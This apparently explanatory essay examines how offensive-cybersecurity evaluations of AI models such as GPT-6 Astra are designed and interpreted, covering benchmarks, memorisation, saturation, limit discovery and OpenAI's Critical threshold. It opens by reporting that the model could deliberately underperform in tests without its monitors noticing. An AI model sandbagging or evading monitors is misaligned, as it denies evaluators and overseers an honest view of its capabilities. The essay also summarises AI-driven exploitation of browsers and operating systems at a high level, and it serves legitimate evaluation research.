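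A model might also fail on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing, which means evaluators can't always tell from a model's written reasoning whether a failure is genuine. The researchers had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the finding doesn't show that it does this on its own.

### Knowing that there is something to find

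A model taking a hacking test can usually guess that the builders hid a weakness, so it has a reason to keep looking after hours of dead ends. An attacker targeting a real company can't be sure there is a weakness to find.

Testers often tell the model much more than that a flaw exists. ExploitBench is a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives the faulty source code, a short description of the flaw, and the repair that later fixed it, and only has to turn the flaw into a working attack. On Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI suite of 22 challenges, the model gets the source code but has to find the flaw itself, and on Irregular's FrontierCyber there may be no usable flaw to find.

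| Suite | What the model knows about the flaw | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | What and where it is | 78.5% | 100% |
| Sandbox Bench | The puzzle format implies that there is one | 1 of 22 (5%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| FrontierCyber | Often nothing | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

The score of 78.5% comes from The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*, and the rest from OpenAI's system card.

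Both models did far better when they were told what the flaw was, which supports the objection. But GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on Sandbox Bench than on FrontierCyber, where it was told less, so the difficulty of the targets also matters. The scoring differs too, because ExploitBench gives partial credit and combines the results of five attempts, which makes high scores easier to reach.

A better-controlled experiment would use the same targets throughout. Testers could mix in copies with the flaw repaired, and tell the model in half of the runs that there might be nothing to find. They could measure how soon it stopped searching and how often it reported a flaw that wasn't there.

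This objection weakens the evidence from passes much more than the evidence from failures, because a model that can't find a weakness when it knows there is one is unlikely to do better without that knowledge.

### Planted flaws and remembered ones

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, so the error-seeding estimate for DARPA's final was probably too low. Testers can use known natural flaws instead, but a model may remember those from its training data.

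*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, presents the model's 100% score on ExploitBench as an achievement and states that the model "saturates" the benchmark, but the system card warns that memory may have inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different flaw in V8 and used it to run its own code. This took skill, but it isn't evidence that the model could exploit an unfamiliar flaw.

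Another benchmark, ExploitGym, does not allow such substitutions. An attempt fails unless an AI judge confirms that the model used the intended flaw.

To check how much memory had contributed, OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra couldn't have read about them because its training data ended on 30 April. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model again succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Memory therefore doesn't fully explain the improvement, although the model may still have recognised similarities to older flaws.

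A test can use natural flaws and still have an unrealistic target. In one FrontierCyber challenge, GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code. But Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines such code, so taking over an ordinary user's browser would have required a second flaw.

### Skills that the builders left out

A suite can only test the skills that its builders thought of. In late 2025, Irregular's article *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* described weaknesses that tests of single tasks were leaving out. Models were good at individual steps, such as writing correct commands and suggesting what to examine next, but in large, open-ended environments they lost track of the overall plan, forgot what they had learned about the network, and failed to change course when a route was blocked.

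Gaps like these make a model look more capable than it is, but a test suite can also fail to reveal a strength. AISI's earlier ranges, for example, gave models little reason to do the kind of original research that the Astra models did on Zero Energy.

This objection applies to failures as well as passes. Failing a test is good evidence of inability only for attacks that need the skill tested. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only about half of its attempts at Irregular's evasion challenges, but that gives little reassurance to an organisation that doesn't monitor its network, because an attacker there has nothing to evade.

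### Missing a sudden improvement

A series of tests that models are expected to pass can miss a jump in capability. In Irregular's private single-task suite, success rates on easy and medium tasks rose steadily over 18 months. On hard tasks, they stayed near zero until mid-2025, then reached roughly 60% by late that year. Without the hard tasks, the suite would have shown only the steady rise. Irregular averaged the results of the leading models at each date, and the scaffolds changed between dates, so better scaffolds may explain part of the jump.

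The logistic curve used for time horizons explains why easy tasks are so insensitive. Suppose that the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, and that a new model has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, while its predecessor's was 4 hours. The curve predicts these success rates:

| Task length for a human expert | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 98% |
| 8 hours | 33% | 67% |

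At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a fourfold increase in the horizon takes more than nine months. On the 15-minute tasks, that increase raises the score by only about four points, which could easily be due to chance even with 100 runs per model.

Irregular's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show the same pattern. On single tasks, the average success rate in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%. On CyScenarioBench's multi-stage scenarios, it rose from 27% to 59%, and on FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. These suites measure different skills, but the single-task scores had little room to rise.

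Irregular sells replacements for tests that have become too easy for AI models, but other evidence supports its account. OpenAI retired two of its own security tests because its models had saturated them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a similar warning from Stanford University's annual AI Index: "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

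Evaluators can guard against missing a jump by including tasks they expect the model to fail and writing down their prediction before the test. AISI had made such a prediction for Zero Energy, which is why the models' success there was so informative.

### What easier tests still contribute

The objections show that a pass on an easy test is weak evidence about harder targets, but such tests still have value because evaluators also use them for other purposes.

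Fixed tasks allow fair comparisons. If two models attempt the same planted network with the same tools and budget, a large difference in their results probably comes from the models. This works only if the scoring stays fixed too. OpenAI changed its scoring of ExploitBench slightly between its reports on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which raised scores a little, so the two models' scores are comparable only within the newer report.

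Testers can also reset a planted network and run the same attack many times to estimate a success rate. Tests on real products rarely allow this. OpenAI's experts had GPT-6 Astra attack a browser and an operating system, as described below, but OpenAI gives no success rate for either. If a model succeeds in its only attempt, its true success rate could be as low as 2.5% (the lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval).

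Easier tests can give an early warning even if they are artificial, because models tend to master single steps before whole attacks. In late 2025, models were quickly solving more of Irregular's hard single tasks but none of its multi-stage scenarios. Less than a year later, by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved 9 of the 10 scenarios in CyScenarioBench at least once. But evaluators can't assume the delay will always be the same, as AISI's mistaken prediction about Zero Energy shows.

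A pass also sets a lower bound on capability, provided the model didn't cheat. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that, after Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. This claim is well judged because it keeps the conditions of the test, and the pass would not support a broader claim that the model could attack companies in general.

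A task that every recent model solves is a useful check on the test setup. If a new model fails it, the testers should look for a broken server, a refusal or deliberate underperformance before concluding that the model is less skilled than its predecessors.

### Raising the difficulty until the model fails

Testers can keep making a scenario harder until the model can no longer solve it, instead of giving every model the same tasks. The US Department of Energy calls this "limit discovery". It is one of two methods in Stormbreaker, a testing environment that the department developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for AI in power systems and other industrial settings. The department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the methods but reports no results.

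Suppose a scenario has six levels of difficulty. The first is a flat network with an old, unpatched server, and each later level adds a protection, such as network zones or intrusion detection. Model A succeeds up to level 2 and Model B up to level 5. A fixed suite containing only the first two levels would give both models 100%. Limit discovery would show the difference, because it raises the difficulty until each model fails or the testers run out of levels. It also makes the testers more likely to see a failure, which is the informative result.

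In the second method, configuration transfer, testers change the model's instructions, tools or environment and measure the effect. They could use it to find out why a model fails at level 3, for example by giving it a better tool or a map of the network. They could also measure how much it helps a model to know that a flaw exists.

The U.S. Department of Energy considers fixed test suites useful for direct comparisons but criticizes them because they usually vary only the model, while the outcome also depends on the instructions, tools and target. As a result, they may not predict how the whole system will perform in a changing workplace.

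One problem with limit discovery is that a model can fail a level through bad luck. A model with an 80% chance of success at each of five levels has only a 33% chance of passing all five with one attempt at each. With three attempts per level, the chance rises to 96%. Testers therefore need to give every model the same number of repeated attempts.

The method also assumes that the levels are correctly ordered by difficulty. GPT-6 Astra did better on FrontierCyber's Hard challenges than on its Medium ones, so a tester who stopped at the first level with disappointing results could have underestimated the model. Testers should try at least one level beyond the apparent limit.

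A third problem is that the protections may at some point close every route. Testers can prevent this by keeping a planted route, with a working reference solution, at every level. But the scenario is then always solvable by design, so although limit discovery makes the results less predictable, a pass is no better evidence about networks that have no planted route.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

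OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. A model reaches the highest level for cybersecurity, Critical, if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about) "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The exploits must cover all levels of severity.
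- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

Both conditions concern hardened targets, and the first requires real ones. A perfect score on planted weaknesses or known flaws can't meet these conditions directly and can only suggest that the model might meet them elsewhere.

#### The evidence for GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on preliminary evaluations and expert judgement, it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that the model had reached the threshold.

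The main pieces of evidence match the first condition to different degrees:

| Evidence | Did the model find unknown flaws? | Was the target real and hardened? | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, original | It didn't need to | Partly: a hardened browser component, not a whole browser | 41 known flaws |
| ExploitBench, newer flaws | Yes, two, although the task didn't require it | Partly, as above | 20 known flaws |
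| Sandbox Bench | Yes | Partly: single components without the outer protections around them | 10 of 22 targets |
| FrontierCyber | Yes, in some challenges | Real, but no success on "fully hardened" targets | 86 of 226 challenges |
| Tests supervised by OpenAI's experts | Yes | Yes | One browser and one operating system |

The expert-supervised tests match the threshold's wording most closely. The experts gave GPT-6 Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools. The model could use the web and run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts watched for safety problems and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

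After 29 hours, the model had found several unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into a working attack. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked the model to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Only the second attack showed that the result carried over to the real target. On the operating system, the model went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

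These tests prove that the model could do this to two hardened products, but two is not obviously "many", and OpenAI doesn't give a minimum number. FrontierCyber adds successful attacks on phones, browsers and cloud databases, but Irregular saw none on the targets it considered fully hardened. OpenAI's conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on judgements about what counts as "many" and "hardened", as well as on test results.

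#### What the benchmark scores added

The benchmarks covered far more cases than the expert-supervised tests could, and they showed that GPT-6 Astra was much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed one level lower, at High. One of them, SRE-Bench, tests whether models can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges in at least one of four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The programs were written privately, so memorization is unlikely to explain the result.

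But the benchmarks couldn't show whether the model had reached Critical, because a model just below the threshold might also have scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI's older tests were even less useful for this decision. It had used two of them, an internal set of CTFs and the CVE-Bench benchmark, to judge whether models were High. Once models saturated both, passing them was equally consistent with High and Critical.

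Saturated benchmarks also could not rule out Critical capability, because that would require the model to fail tasks. Low scores on a well-run test that was easier than real hardened systems would have been good evidence that GPT-6 Astra was below the threshold. Without such scores, "cannot rule out" accurately described OpenAI's position in August.

How much a pass should affect a decision depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose that a developer adopts its strictest safeguards whenever the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds 20%. Take the easy test from the start of this section, which 95% of able models and 60% of the others pass:

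| Chance before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61%: strict safeguards | 11%: lighter safeguards |
| 15% | 22%: strict safeguards | 2%: lighter safeguards |

A developer who starts at 50% would already have strict safeguards, so only a failure could change anything. For a developer who starts at 15%, a pass is weak evidence but enough to cross the threshold for strict safeguards. An early pass on an easy test can therefore justify precautions without proving that they are necessary.

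OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol has since placed both models at Critical, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If OpenAI already expects a new model to be Critical, passing another test won't change the safeguards. A credible failure might, but that requires a test the model has a real chance of failing.
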